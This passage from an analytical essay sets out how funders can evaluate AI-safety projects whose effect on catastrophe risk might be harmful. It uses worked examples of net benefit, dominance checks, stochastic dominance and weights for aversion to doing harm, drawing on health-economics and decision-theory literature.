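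0.9 × 1.25 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.25 × 100 = 1.125 − 2.5, or about −1.4.

The sign changes whenever the large future is worth more than 45 times as much as the small one, even though the average of every input is the same. People who expect humanity to settle the galaxy would consider that ratio modest.

Such a correlation may not exist. One could argue that humanity will expand fast only if AI becomes extremely capable, and that open research is most dangerous in those worlds. But safety research might also be most useful there, and the correlation would then raise A's value. Rethink Priorities says that such links are under-explored and that it isn't obvious there are any critical ones. Without a specific mechanism, it is reasonable to start by assuming independence, but a conclusion that depends on the very long run is fragile.

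A funder who counts only basis points avoids this problem, since A removes 1.1 bp in either case. But correlations among the four inputs can still distort the estimate. For example, ambitious projects may have larger effects but also be more likely to backfire. Suppose A's benefit is equally likely to be 2 or 6 bp, the harm is always half the benefit, and q is 90% for the smaller effect and 50% for the larger. The average benefit is still 4 bp and the average q is still 70%, but the expected effect is 0.8 bp instead of 1.1. An evaluator can deal with this by calculating the effect in two or three scenarios, each with its own inputs, and averaging the results instead of the inputs.

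### Where q and r could come from

Rethink Priorities originally meant its defaults to reflect the best evidence and expert opinion. Its team couldn't agree on the values, and one of the makers told forum users to put "very little trust" in the published ones. A user objected that many people would rely on the defaults anyway, including some of those Rethink Priorities most wanted to influence. The team accepted the criticism and suggested that a later version could let users switch between sets of defaults from people with different views. In Rethink Priorities' exercise with twelve hypothetical projects, Duffy also chose the inputs by judgement, setting harm at between 0.1 and 1 times the benefit.

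Of the two inputs, r is probably the easier to estimate, because an evaluator can work it out from a specific route to harm. For example, if the main worry is a seven-day speed-up that adds about 2 bp, and the benefit is 4 bp, then r is 0.5.

The formula uses the average harm, but an expert asked how bad a backfire would be may describe a typical one. Suppose 95% of A's possible backfires would add 1 bp and the other 5% would add 21 bp. The average is 2 bp, twice the typical harm. An evaluator who used 1 bp would estimate A's effect at 1.25 bp and leave out the worst cases.

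One way to estimate q is from the record of similar projects. If reviewers looked back at ten grants like A and judged that seven had done good, the estimate would be 70%. But with only ten grants, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 93%, and its lower end is only just above A's break-even point. The reviewers would also be judging effects that nobody can observe directly, and if several grants rested on the same theory, the sample would contain fewer than ten independent tests.

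The figures from Karnofsky and Schmied are poor substitutes, since neither is an estimate of q for one project over the coming decades.

The type of project also gives some indication of q. Clatterbuck suggests that effects are easier to predict when an action changes one part of a well-understood system, such as giving a hospital protective equipment, than when it changes the system itself. Effects are even harder to predict when they depend on how people respond to one another. For example, an attempt to prevent nuclear war might make it more likely. On this reasoning, a cheap safeguard for one known fault should have a higher q than a campaign to change how governments regulate AI. This is a philosopher's suggestion, not a measured pattern, and it doesn't indicate which project has the larger benefit.

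An evaluator doesn't always need a precise estimate of q, the chance that an effect is good. For A, it is enough to know whether q exceeds one third, or 64% if the alternative is B. Reviewers may find it easier to agree on that than on a number. It also helps to get an estimate from at least one critic of the project. If an advocate puts A's q at 90% and a critic puts it at 30%, the average of 60% gives an expected effect of 0.8 bp, but the critic's figure gives −0.1 bp. Reporting only the average would hide their disagreement about whether A should happen at all.

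### How discount factors hide harm

Many estimates start with the benefit if everything goes well and multiply it by discounts for risks such as the research failing or nobody using it. Each discount is between 0 and 1, so the result can never be negative.

Some discount always gives the right expected value for a project that does good on average, but it does not show the project's risk of doing harm. A's 1.1 bp is 27.5% of its 4 bp benefit. A project with a 27.5% chance of removing 4 bp and no chance of doing harm has the same discounted value, but a funder who dislikes the risk of doing harm would not regard the two as equal. Rethink Priorities considered discounting for failure and chose to simulate it instead for a similar reason. Each simulation in its model records the full value of a success, no value, or a negative value, so users can see how often a project fails or backfires.

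*Assessment of AI safety agendas* makes a related criticism of a popular method for comparing problems, associated with 80,000 Hours, which multiplies a problem's scale by how neglected and how solvable it is. The post argues that assessments of AI safety research should also include a factor for uncertainty about the sign of its impact. Its example of work that could go badly wrong is research on connecting brains to computers. The bracket in the formula, q − (1 − q) × r, can serve as that factor. It equals 1 if the project is certain to do good and −r if it is certain to do harm, and for A it is 0.55. A discount between 0 and 1 would not solve the problem, because the method's three numbers are all positive and their product would stay positive.

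*What is the expected value of working on AI safety* (2026), an essay by a first-year university student, comes with a public calculator that has the same gap. The calculator multiplies the chance of an AI catastrophe by the amount that research reduces it, the productivity of a new researcher, the share of the work that nobody else would have done, and the number of people at stake. By default, each doubling of total research effort cuts the risk by 5%. The estimated good done by one early-career researcher equals that of giving about $5.1 million a year to GiveWell's recommended charities. The student chose cautious inputs and presented the result as a lower bound.

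One commenter wrote that the biggest omission was the possibility that safety research does net harm, and argued that much past research had done so by making AI easier to sell. The student hadn't considered this, and suggested a 90% chance that research lowers the risk and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by the same amount. With q at 90% and r at 1, the bracket is 0.8, and the $5.1 million becomes roughly $4.1 million. With q at Karnofsky's 51%, it becomes about $100,000, and at 45% it is about −$500,000, so the original figure was not a lower bound.

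A later correction to the calculator concerned the chance of AI catastrophe. The student had attributed an estimate of 0.75% to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, but a member of the group pointed out that its published estimate was 25%. Correcting this 33-fold error would make the result far larger, but no setting in the calculator, including this one, could make the result negative.

The reader who raised the omission was unsure how to put harm into the model, and thought the numbers mattered less than the explanation behind them. The reader advised against anyone starting a career in AI safety without a theory of why past safety work did harm and a plan to avoid repeating it. A funder can ask an applicant for both, and a q of 70% is hard to defend if the applicant has neither.

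## Checking for dominated options, and why ratios mislead

A funder would normally divide the project's cost by its expected effect to get a cost per basis point. That works when every option costs money and lowers risk, but fails when the effect can be negative.

Suppose one project costs $100 million and adds 2 bp of risk. Its cost per basis point removed is $100 million ÷ −2, or −$50 million. Another project saves $100 million and removes 2 bp, perhaps by closing a laboratory running dangerous experiments. Its ratio is −$100 million ÷ 2, which is also −$50 million, yet a funder should refuse the first project and accept the second.

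Ranking by "lower is better" doesn't help. If the harmful project cost $200 million instead of $100 million, its ratio would fall to −$100 million, so wasting more money would move it up the list. If the money-saving project removed only 1 bp, its ratio would also fall to −$100 million, so doing less good would move it up too. Inverting the ratio creates a similar problem. The harmful project scores −20 bp per $1 billion at its original cost and −10 at double the cost, which looks like an improvement.

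### The cost-effectiveness plane

Health economists avoid the confusion by plotting each option on a chart called the cost-effectiveness plane. The horizontal axis shows an option's extra effect relative to a comparator, and the vertical axis shows its extra cost. The comparator sits where the axes cross, and every other option falls into one of four quadrants.

| Quadrant | Extra cost | Effect on risk | Ratio | What to do |
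|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northeast | Costs more | Lowers it | Positive | Accept if the cost per bp is low enough |
| Southeast | Saves money | Lowers it | Negative | Accept |
| Northwest | Costs more | Raises it | Negative | Reject |
| Southwest | Saves money | Raises it | Positive | Accept if the saving per bp is high enough |

Decisions in the two negative quadrants are easy, and the ratio adds nothing to them. O'Mahony (2020), in *Does Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Really Need to Abandon the Incremental Cost-Effectiveness Ratio*, treats it as settled that analysts should not report ratios from either quadrant.

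The problem is less obvious in the southwest quadrant because the ratio is positive, but a high ratio is good there. Suppose a funder replaces project A, which costs $100 million and removes 1.1 bp, with a $20 million programme that removes 0.3 bp. The switch saves $80 million and gives up 0.8 bp, so it saves $100 million for each basis point lost. O'Mahony proposes assigning the ratio to the more effective option and using the other as the comparator. A then costs an extra $100 million for each extra basis point removed, and a low ratio is good again.

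### Why averaging ratios fails

A project whose sign is uncertain can fall in more than one quadrant. In a simulation, A falls in the northeast when it removes 4 bp, in the northwest when it adds 2 bp, and on the vertical axis when it has no effect. Calculating a ratio for each simulated outcome and averaging the ratios gives a meaningless result.

A's ratio is $25 million per basis point in the good outcome and −$50 million in the bad one. When A has no effect, the ratio is undefined because the divisor is zero. If the evaluator drops those cases, the average ratio is 0.7 × 25 − 0.3 × 50, or $2.5 million per basis point. The correct figure is $100 million divided by 1.1, or about $91 million per basis point, so the average makes A look about 36 times as cost-effective as it is. If the bad outcome added only 1 bp, A would be a better project, but the average ratio would become −$12.5 million.

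Results close to zero distort the average ratio even more. Suppose an evaluator runs a model of another $100 million project with four equally plausible sets of inputs, and the expected effects are 4, 2, 0.01 and −1 bp. The four ratios average about $2.5 billion per basis point, nearly all of it from the third run. If that run had given −0.01 instead, the average would be about −$2.5 billion. Dividing the cost by the average effect gives about $80 million per basis point in both cases.

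Basis points per $1 billion are safer to average because the denominator is the cost, which is usually known. But the average still can't rank harmful projects correctly.

Reporting uncertainty as a range also fails for ratios when the effect could be negative. If the effect of a $100 million project could be anywhere from −0.5 to 2 bp, its cost per basis point could be anything above $50 million or anything below −$200 million. These values don't form a useful range, because the best and worst cases lie on either side of a gap and effects near zero produce ratios at both extremes. Stinnett and Mullahy (1998) argued in *Net Health Benefits* that confidence intervals for cost-effectiveness ratios are unsuitable in many situations, and proposed a different measure.

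### Net benefit

Their measure, now usually called net benefit, replaces the division with a subtraction:

net benefit = price per bp × basis points removed − cost.

The price is the most the funder will pay to remove one basis point. At $100 million, the figure the forum questioner was comfortable with, the harmful project has a net benefit of −$300 million and the money-saving project has a net benefit of +$300 million.

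| Option | Cost | Risk removed | Cost per bp | Net benefit at $100 million per bp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No project | $0 | 0 | None | $0 |
| A | $100 million | 1.1 bp | $91 million | +$10 million |
| B | $100 million | 0.925 bp | $108 million | −$7.5 million |
| C | $90 million | 1.3 bp | $69 million | +$40 million |
| Harmful project | $100 million | −2 bp | −$50 million | −$300 million |
| Money-saving project | −$100 million | 2 bp | −$50 million | +$300 million |

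A higher net benefit is better in every quadrant. An effect near zero causes no trouble because nothing is divided by it. The average net benefit over many simulations equals the net benefit of the average effect. For example, the uncertain project with an effect between −0.5 and 2 bp has a net benefit between −$150 million and +$100 million.

Stinnett and Mullahy's version expresses the result in units of health instead of money. A comes to +0.1 basis points and B to −0.075. B's figure is negative because, at that price, the same $100 million could remove a full basis point elsewhere. O'Mahony thinks this version may help committees that dislike setting a price on health, because it shows them that a bad purchase gives up health, not just money.

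Paulden (2020), in *Calculating and Interpreting ICERs and Net Benefit*, considers ratios unnecessary. Net benefit can identify the best option, as ratios can, and it also shows how far ahead that option is. O'Mahony agrees that net benefit has important advantages but would keep ratios alongside it, because readers can compare a ratio with their own price for a year of healthy life, while a net benefit has one "baked-in". He recalls American studies that declared treatments good value at well over $100,000 per year of healthy life, where he then found that the analysts had assumed a limit of $200,000.

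That risk is larger for catastrophes, where the price is much less settled. At $1 billion per basis point, A's net benefit is $1 billion and B's is $825 million. At $50 million, the net benefits of A, B and C are all negative. A grantmaker could make almost any useful project look excellent or hopeless by choosing the price after seeing the result. The grantmaker therefore needs to fix and publish the price first, and it helps to give the net benefit at two or three prices.

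A funder who doesn't want to state what a basis point is worth can work out a price from its budget. *Incremental Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, a set of teaching slides, gives an example in which a health service funds programmes from lowest to highest cost per unit of health until the money runs out. The last programme it funds costs $0.67 per unit with a budget of $100, and $0.80 with a budget of $150. The service can use that last cost as its price, because a little more or less money would gain or lose health at roughly that rate.

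### Three checks that need no price

Al Sabahi and Almasharfi (2024), in *Incremental Cost-effectiveness Thresholds for Policy Decision-makers*, note that net benefit makes separate checks for dominated options unnecessary, since such options never have the highest net benefit. But they add that calculating it requires a price. The checks are still worth doing first because their results hold at any price, so people who disagree about what a basis point is worth can agree on them.

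The first check removes every project that costs money and is expected to raise risk. Doing nothing dominates such a project because it is both cheaper and safer. In the teaching slides, this check removes a programme that costs $40 and loses 30 years of healthy life. Another programme saves $20 and gains 20 years, and the service adopts it at once. Both programmes have negative ratios, so an analyst who removed every programme with a negative ratio would also remove the best one on the list.

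A passes this check, despite its 15% chance of doing harm, because its expected effect is positive.

The slides assume that no programme's effect depends on which others the funder chooses, which may be false in AI safety. The forum essay on reckless and cautious companies argued that technical research could lower risk if paired with strong policy work and raise it otherwise. If research alone would add 0.2 bp of risk and research plus a campaign would remove 1 bp, the funder should reject research alone and list the combination as a separate option.

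The second check drops any option if an alternative is better on cost or effect and no worse on the other. C costs $10 million less than A and removes 0.2 bp more, so C dominates A on cost and expected effect.

An evaluator who compares only A and B will miss this. A is better than B because it removes more risk for the same money, but A is never the right purchase when C is available. A funder with $200 million who picks A and B removes 2.025 bp. Picking C and B instead removes 2.225 bp and leaves $10 million unspent.

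C is also cheaper and more effective than B, but that doesn't eliminate B, because dominance rules out an option only when choosing the better one means giving up the other. A and C are the same research released in two ways, so the funder can have only one of them. B is separate work, and a funder with enough money can pay for both B and C.

In practice C may not be on the list, because funders compare the applications they receive and A's team may have applied only for open release. An evaluator can ask every applicant for a cheaper version and a safer one before ranking the options.

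C's advantage also depends on the estimates. If restricting release meant fewer people used the results, C's chance of having any effect might fall from 50% to 40%. C would then remove 1.04 bp, slightly less than A, and neither would dominate. A's extra 0.06 bp would cost $10 million, or about $167 million per basis point, so the choice would depend on the price.

**Extended dominance.** Some options pass the second check but are worse than a mixture of two others. Suppose a programme comes in three sizes, and the funder can choose only one.

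| Size | Cost | Risk removed | Extra cost per extra bp, compared with the next smaller size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $20 million | 0.3 bp | $67 million |
| Medium | $60 million | 0.5 bp | $200 million |
| Large | $100 million | 1.1 bp | $67 million |

No single size dominates the medium one, since the small size achieves less and the large size costs more. But going from small to medium costs $200 million per extra basis point, while going from medium to large costs only $67 million. Anyone willing to pay for the first step should also be willing to pay for the second. NCPE, which assesses medicines for Ireland's health service, defines extended dominance as this pattern, in which an option has a higher incremental ratio than a more effective alternative.

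Running the medium programme at two identical sites would cost a funder $120 million and remove 1.0 bp. Running the small programme at one site and the large programme at the other would also cost $120 million but remove 1.4 bp. Medium is therefore not the best of the three at any price per basis point, which leaves small and large to compare. Large costs $80 million more than small and removes 0.8 bp more, or $100 million per additional basis point. A funder willing to pay less than that per basis point should prefer small to large, and one willing to pay more should prefer large.

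The argument requires that the funder can mix sizes or afford the large one. A funder with exactly $60 million and one site can do neither, and so chooses between medium and small with $40 million left over. Small is still better if the $40 million can remove more than 0.2 bp somewhere else. At B's rate it would remove 0.37 bp, if the funder could fund part of B.

Dominated options need to be removed before ratios are calculated, because comparing an option with a dominated one can make it look like better value than it is. The teaching slides compare nine ways of protecting people with HIV from other infections. One combination of drugs seems to cost $3,467 per year of healthy life gained when compared with the next cheaper option, which is dominated. Compared with the best cheaper option, it costs $35,722 per year gained, about ten times as much, and is then ruled out by extended dominance.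 O'Mahony cites a review in which nearly a third of cost-effectiveness studies of bowel cancer screening had failed to make these step-by-step comparisons properly.

### Comparing the whole range of outcomes

All three checks use expected effects. C dominates A on that basis, but A could still turn out better, since its best outcome is 4 bp and C's is 3 bp. A funder might want to know whether one project is better across the whole range of outcomes.

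The strictest test is statewise dominance. One option dominates another in this sense if it does at least as well however the world turns out, and better in at least one possible case. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, illustrates how easily an obviously better option can fail this test. One ticket pays $1 if a coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if the same coin lands tails. The second ticket fails because it pays nothing on heads, when the first pays $1.

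Stochastic dominance depends only on the chance of each result, not on which case produces it. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of outcome, and a higher chance of reaching at least one. Both tickets give a 50% chance of at least $1, but only the second gives any chance of $2, so the second dominates. Tarsney knows of no widely discussed theory of how people should choose that permits picking a stochastically dominated option. People with very different attitudes to risk can therefore agree to reject such an option.

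For the three projects, the chances of reaching each level are as follows.

| Outcome at least this good | Do nothing | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes 4 bp | 0% | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| Removes 3 bp | 0% | 35% | 0% | 45% |
| Removes 2 bp | 0% | 35% | 47.5% | 45% |
| Adds no risk | 100% | 85% | 97.5% | 95% |
| Adds no more than 1 bp | 100% | 85% | 100% | 100% |

A is more likely to remove 3 or 4 bp, and B is more likely to remove 2 bp or to avoid harm, so neither dominates the other. C doesn't dominate A, because only A can remove 4 bp. C doesn't dominate B either, though it falls short by only 2.5 percentage points in each of two rows.

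If the funder measures outcomes by the difference a project makes, no project that can backfire dominates doing nothing, because doing nothing is certain to add no risk. Even a one-in-a-million chance of backfire rules out dominance. Doing nothing doesn't dominate the projects either, since each might help. So the dominance test can't settle whether to fund a project whose sign is in doubt.

### Differences made and the state of the world

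In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) show that dominance can depend on this choice of measure. In their example, a coin toss decides how good the world will be if someone does nothing, with 10 units of value on heads and none on tails. One action adds 10 units either way, so the world ends up at 20 or 10 units. Another adds nothing on heads and slightly more than 20 units on tails, so the world ends up at 10 or slightly more than 20 units.

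The second action dominates when the two are judged by the state of the world, because both give a half chance of 10 and the second gives a better outcome with the remaining half chance. But neither dominates when they are judged by the difference they make, since the first is certain to add 10 and the second may add nothing. Greaves and colleagues argue that someone who purely wants the world to be better must choose the second.

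The same change of measure has a large effect when applied to catastrophes. The 4 bp and −2 bp in A's row are changes in the probability of a catastrophe, but the catastrophe itself either happens or doesn't. Suppose the baseline risk is 10%. A lowers it to 9.989%, after accounting for A's chance of backfiring. B lowers it to 9.99075%, and C to 9.987%. When only two outcomes are possible, the option with the higher chance of the good one stochastically dominates. On this measure, C dominates A, A dominates B, and B dominates doing nothing.

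With more than two outcomes, this argument can fail. In the earlier example, A removes 1.25 bp of risk if humanity's future would be small and adds 0.25 bp if it would be large. A raises the chance of some future but lowers the chance of a large one, so neither A nor doing nothing dominates the other.

### How background uncertainty can restore dominance

Tarsney, a philosopher, found that something similar can happen when outcomes vary in size. He starts with a gamble that has a 50% chance of saving two lives and a 50% chance of causing one death, for an expected value of half a life saved. Taken alone, it doesn't dominate doing nothing, because it might cause a death.

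Now suppose that what matters is the total value of the world, and that nobody knows what that total would be without the gamble. Pick any target for the total. The gamble turns a miss into a hit if it succeeds and the rest of the world falls short of the target by up to two lives. It turns a hit into a miss if it fails and the rest of the world exceeds the target by less than one life. Success and failure are equally likely, but the first range is twice as wide as the second. The gamble therefore improves the chance of reaching the target unless the rest of the world is much more likely to land just above the target than just below it.

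If that holds for every target, the gamble stochastically dominates doing nothing. It will hold if the probability density of the background total never changes by more than a factor of two within any range of three lives. Very wide uncertainty about the background total easily meets that condition.

In general, enough background uncertainty of the right kind makes the option with the higher expected value dominant. The background total has to be independent of which option the person chooses and how it turns out, and the overall value has to be the sum of the background total and the option's outcome. The probability of extreme totals has to fall slowly enough, as it does with exponential tails but not with those of a normal distribution. The uncertainty also has to be large compared with the stakes. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018), in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, independently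 proved that whenever one option has a higher average than another, some independent risk exists that would make the first dominant. Their proof doesn't show that anyone's actual uncertainty takes that form.

Tarsney thinks people who care about the total value of the world face heavy-tailed uncertainty about it. Nobody knows how large the universe is or how many beings with good or bad lives it contains, and no known limit rules out enormous numbers. Anyone who gives even a little credence to a heavy-tailed distribution has a heavy-tailed distribution overall, because that possibility accounts for most of the probability of sufficiently extreme values.

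Ordinary gambles can be dominant with much less background uncertainty. Tarsney assumes a 95% chance that the background total falls within 500 lives of its average, keeps the chance of causing a death at 50%, and varies the chance of saving two lives. The gamble has positive expected value when that last chance exceeds 25%, and is dominant above about 25.2%.

It seems odd that a grant decision on Earth should depend on how many happy creatures live in other galaxies. Tarsney answers with the case of Methuselah, the only being in the universe, who can have 100 happy years for certain or a 10% chance of 1,500. Either choice seems reasonable. In a second version of the case, a magic box will add a random and possibly huge number of happy or unhappy years to whatever he gets. The safe choice no longer guarantees him 100 happy years, and the gamble gives him a better chance of reaching any given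 total, including 100.

The result is weaker when an option's advantage comes from a tiny chance of an enormous gain. If the gamble could save 2,000 lives instead of two, its expected value would be positive at a 0.025% chance of success, but with the same background it would be dominant only above 0.3%, 12 times as high. Tarsney also compares saving one life for certain with a small chance of securing an astronomically large future. If the background uncertainty is on the scale of a billion lives, the second option can't be dominant when its chance of success is below roughly one in a billion.

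Suppose $100 million could save 15,000 lives for certain. By the same rough rule, the threshold would be 15,000 times as high, or about 0.15 bp. A's net 1.1 bp exceeds it, but a project of the same cost that removed 0.01 bp would fall below it. Wider background uncertainty would lower the threshold, and Tarsney thinks a billion lives is a conservative figure.

The independence condition is also open to doubt. Someone unsure whether digital minds matter morally is unsure both how much value the universe contains and how much a project protecting such minds would add. Infinite worlds are another difficulty, and Tarsney offers little in response beyond noting that they are at least as serious a problem for expected value.

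Tarsney then proposes replacing expected value altogether with stochastic dominance, so that a choice is irrational only if another option dominates it. Sempere (2022), who estimated the cost of a basis point under the name NunoSempere, calls this "absurd" in *Infinite Ethics 101* but accepts dominance as a backup when expected values fail. For example, a 1% chance and a 10% chance of an infinite reward both have infinite expected value, but the 10% chance stochastically dominates if everything else is equal.

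Tarsney assumes precise probabilities, which is the most important limit for a funder unsure of the sign. Background uncertainty can favour the option with the higher expected value only if the funder knows which option that is. If the chance that an effect of A is good (q) is 70%, A removes 1.1 bp on average and dominates doing nothing, judged by whether a catastrophe happens. If q is 30%, A adds 0.1 bp on average, and doing nothing dominates A.

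## How aversion to doing harm changes the ranking

When A and B are judged by the difference they make, neither dominates the other, so the choice between them depends on the funder's attitude to risk.

Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* opens with a choice between a 99% chance of saving 10 people and a 1% chance of saving 1,200. A funder who maximises expected value chooses the 1% chance, which saves 12 people on average, compared with 9.9 for the other option. Someone else may prefer the 99% chance because the alternative will almost certainly achieve nothing. Difference-making risk aversion means giving extra weight to the chance that one's own action does nothing or does harm. A different kind of caution is to give extra weight to the worst states of the world, whoever causes them.

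People use "risk aversion" to mean either wanting to be sure of making a difference or fearing a terrible world, but the two can favour opposite choices. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Greaves pointed out that anyone who wants to be sure of making a difference should avoid work on extinction risk, because one person's contribution has only a minuscule chance of determining whether humanity goes extinct early. Someone who mainly fears a terrible world may have more reason than most to do that work.

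### Counting harm more heavily than benefit

The simplest way to express aversion to doing harm is to multiply the expected harm by a weight, k. At k = 1, the funder maximises expected value. At k = 3, adding 1 bp of risk cancels the benefit of removing 3 bp.

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) proposes a weight of this kind for automated decisions, with medicine as its main example. A disease kills half of those who go untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, so 80% survive. Another cures 80% and kills 20%, half of whom would have lived without it. Compared with no treatment, the first saves 30% of patients and harms nobody, while the second saves 40% but kills 10% who would otherwise have lived. Because the survival rates are equal, any k above 1 favours the first treatment.

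Counting only deaths in a trial wouldn't distinguish the two treatments, because nobody can observe what would have happened to a patient otherwise. Richens and colleagues therefore need a causal model to calculate harm. A funder needs one too, since a record of catastrophes wouldn't show which ones a grant had caused.

For the three projects, the weighted values are:

- A: 1.4 − 0.3k
- B: 0.95 − 0.025k
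- C: 1.35 − 0.05k

| Harm weight (k) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 bp | 0.925 bp | 1.3 bp |
| 2 | 0.8 bp | 0.9 bp | 1.25 bp |
| 5 | −0.1 bp | 0.825 bp | 1.1 bp |
| 20 | −4.6 bp | 0.45 bp | 0.35 bp |

B overtakes A once k exceeds 0.45 ÷ 0.275, or about 1.64. A funder who thinks harm is 1.5 times as bad as a missed benefit still prefers A, and one who thinks it is twice as bad prefers B. When k is above about 4.7, A is worse than no project. C ranks above B until k reaches 16, so restricting release makes the research acceptable to far more cautious funders, even though it adds only 0.2 bp of expected value.

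Giving harm more weight (a higher k) also raises the chance of a good effect that a project needs to break even. If the harm is r times as large as the benefit, that chance is kr ÷ (1 + kr). For A, it rises from 33% at k = 1 to 50% at k = 2.

k expresses what the funder cares about, so no evidence can show that it should be 2. But the funder only has to decide whether k is above or below 1.64. The funder also shouldn't use k to account for doubts about the estimates. A funder who suspects that the applicants have understated the harm should raise the estimated odds or size of the harm, and choose k separately.

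### The same weight with a different comparator

All of these values compare doing a project with doing no project. Changing the comparator can change a ranking that uses a harm weight, but not a ranking by expected value.

If k = 1.5 and A's results are independent of B's, A is worth 0.95 bp and B about 0.91 bp compared with no project, so A is slightly better. For a funder who had already planned to do B, switching to A has an expected gain of 1.09 bp from the cases where A turns out better and an expected loss of 0.91 bp from the cases where it turns out worse. The switch is worth 1.09 − 1.5 × 0.91, or about −0.28 bp, so the funder stays with B. For a funder who had planned to do A, the expected gain and loss are swapped, so switching to B is worth about −0.72 bp. Two funders with identical estimates and attitudes would therefore each keep the project they had already planned.

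*Better difference-making views*, an online essay that is sympathetic to caution about one's own impact, criticises this as status quo bias. It also argues that the attitude may favour doing nothing, because almost every action has remote side effects. Suppose acting and not acting each have a 50% chance of eventually leading to a tornado, but in different circumstances. The world is equally safe either way, but someone who is risk-averse about the difference they make will still refuse to act, because they give more weight to the tornado they might cause than to the one they might prevent.

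Aversion to the worst states of the world doesn't have this problem. A funder with this aversion ranks the worlds that would result from A, from B and from no project, and the ranking is the same whichever option the funder had planned.

### When having no effect also counts against a project

A harm weight does not account for the 50% chance that A does nothing. A funder can account for it with a rule that the philosopher Lara Buchak has defended. The rule starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a number smaller than its probability. In a simple version, that number is the square of the probability.

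A's worst outcome is −2 bp. It has an 85% chance of an effect of at least zero, which is 2 bp better, and a 35% chance of a further 4 bp. The rule squares these probabilities, so A is worth −2 + 0.85² × 2 + 0.35² × 4, or about −0.07 bp. B is worth 0.40 bp and C 0.51 bp. A ranks just below no project, mainly because the rule counts a 35% chance of success as only about 12%.

That calculation counts any fall in the probability of catastrophe as a success. A stricter funder might count only catastrophes actually prevented or caused. A has about a 1.4 in 10,000 chance of preventing one and a 0.3 in 10,000 chance of causing one. Squaring reduces the weight on preventing one to about 2 in 100 million. The weight on causing one doubles to 0.6 in 10,000, because squaring the 0.99997 chance of not causing one gives about 0.99994. All three projects are then worse than doing nothing, and B is the least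 bad. The funder's view of what counts as making a difference can matter more than the choice between A and B.

### Duffy's twelve projects under different attitudes

Duffy's 2023 study for Rethink Priorities applied several such rules to its twelve hypothetical $100 million projects. The comparisons were bed nets from the Against Malaria Foundation, cage-free campaigns for hens, and two ways of helping farmed shrimp (stunning them before slaughter and reducing ammonia in their water). Duffy measured outcomes in years of healthy human life or the animal equivalent, and counted only people living in the next 120 to 180 years.

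Without risk aversion, the malaria charity produces about 19 units per $1,000. The hen campaigns produce 1,132 or 73, depending on how much a hen's welfare counts. Two of the catastrophe projects, scenarios 7 and 9, produce similar amounts, 844 and 806, but their risks are very different. Scenario 7 has a 90% chance of having an effect and, if it does, a 10% chance that the effect is harmful. Scenario 9 has a 20% chance of having an effect and, if it does, a 45% chance that the effect is harmful.

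Multiplying out the probabilities gives scenarios 7 and 9 the same 9% chance of doing harm. Scenario 7 has an 81% chance of doing good, compared with 11% for scenario 9. Scenario 9's successes are about ten times as large as scenario 7's, and its backfires are more than ten times as large. With the relative size of harm set at the middle of Duffy's ranges, scenario 7's value stays positive until k, the weight on harm, reaches about 26, and scenario 9's until k reaches about 2.2.

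Duffy used four kinds of risk-averse model. Two count only catastrophes actually prevented or caused. One is rank-based, like Buchak's rule, and the other gives outcomes more weight the worse they are. The third counts a change in the probability of catastrophe as making a difference, but gives extra weight to the most pessimistic estimates of that change. The fourth gives extra weight to avoiding the worst states of the world.

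The results range from large positive to large negative numbers, so the summary table reports them as signed logarithms. A score of 2 means 10², or 100 units per $1,000, and a score of −2 means −100. Anything between −1 and 1 unit appears as roughly zero. Small differences in the scores are easy to underrate, since 2.9 is about six times as good as 2.1. Converted back, with the scores in brackets, the results for the two projects and the malaria charity are:

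| Attitude | Scenario 7 | Scenario 9 | Malaria nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 844 (2.9) | 806 (2.9) | 19 (1.3) |
| Actual difference, rank-based, low aversion | −16 (−1.2) | −500 (−2.7) | 20 (1.3) |
| Actual difference, weighted by size, low aversion | 100 (2.0) | −500 (−2.7) | 16 (1.2) |
| Change in probability, lower aversion | 790 (2.9) | 200 (2.3) | 20 (1.3) |
| Change in probability, higher aversion | 630 (2.8) | −400 (−2.6) | 16 (1.2) |
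| Worst states, moderate aversion | 130 (2.1) | 130 (2.1) | 20 (1.3) |

Under both models that count actual differences, all seven projects with a 45% chance that an effect is harmful rank below doing nothing, even at low levels of aversion. This is the study's most useful result for a funder who thinks an effect of AI safety work is about as likely to be harmful as beneficial.

Duffy's text is less reliable on the projects with a 10% chance of a harmful effect. It says that the two models give approximately the same results and that these projects are net positive under a small to moderate amount of aversion. But the table gives scenario 7 a value of −16 units under the rank-based model and 100 under the other. Under the rank-based model, scenario 4, which has the smallest effects of the four projects compared here, is slightly positive, and scenario 6, whose effects are larger but still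 smaller than scenario 7's, is about zero. Scenario 10, with effects ten times as large as scenario 7's, is positive by a wide margin. Duffy doesn't explain why the sign changes from positive to negative and back as the effects grow. The rank-based values for scenarios 4, 6 and 7 are small compared with their risk-neutral values, so the safest reading is that this model doesn't clearly show whether they are net positive.

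Scenario 7 does well under the model that counts a change in probability as a result. It keeps about three quarters of its value at the higher level of aversion, because it very probably lowers the risk by some amount. This model probably suits a funder who already measures results in basis points. A funder who counts only catastrophes actually prevented will find hardly any project attractive.

### Aversion to the worst states of the world

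If catastrophe is the worst thing that can happen, a funder who gives extra weight to the worst states should value preventing it more. Suppose the baseline risk is 10%, and apply the squared weights to the state of the world instead of to the difference made. The 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe then counts as 81%. Raising that chance by A's 1.1 bp adds about 2 bp, so A is worth 1.8 times as much as under expected value. B and C gain by the same factor, so the order stays C, A, B. The value of a charity that adds a fixed benefit in every state of the world doesn't change, so catastrophe work becomes more attractive by comparison.

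The effect can reverse, though. With squared weights, the factor is twice the chance of avoiding catastrophe, so it falls below 1 if catastrophe is more likely than not. In that case, a pessimist who uses these weights discounts survival because it is unlikely.

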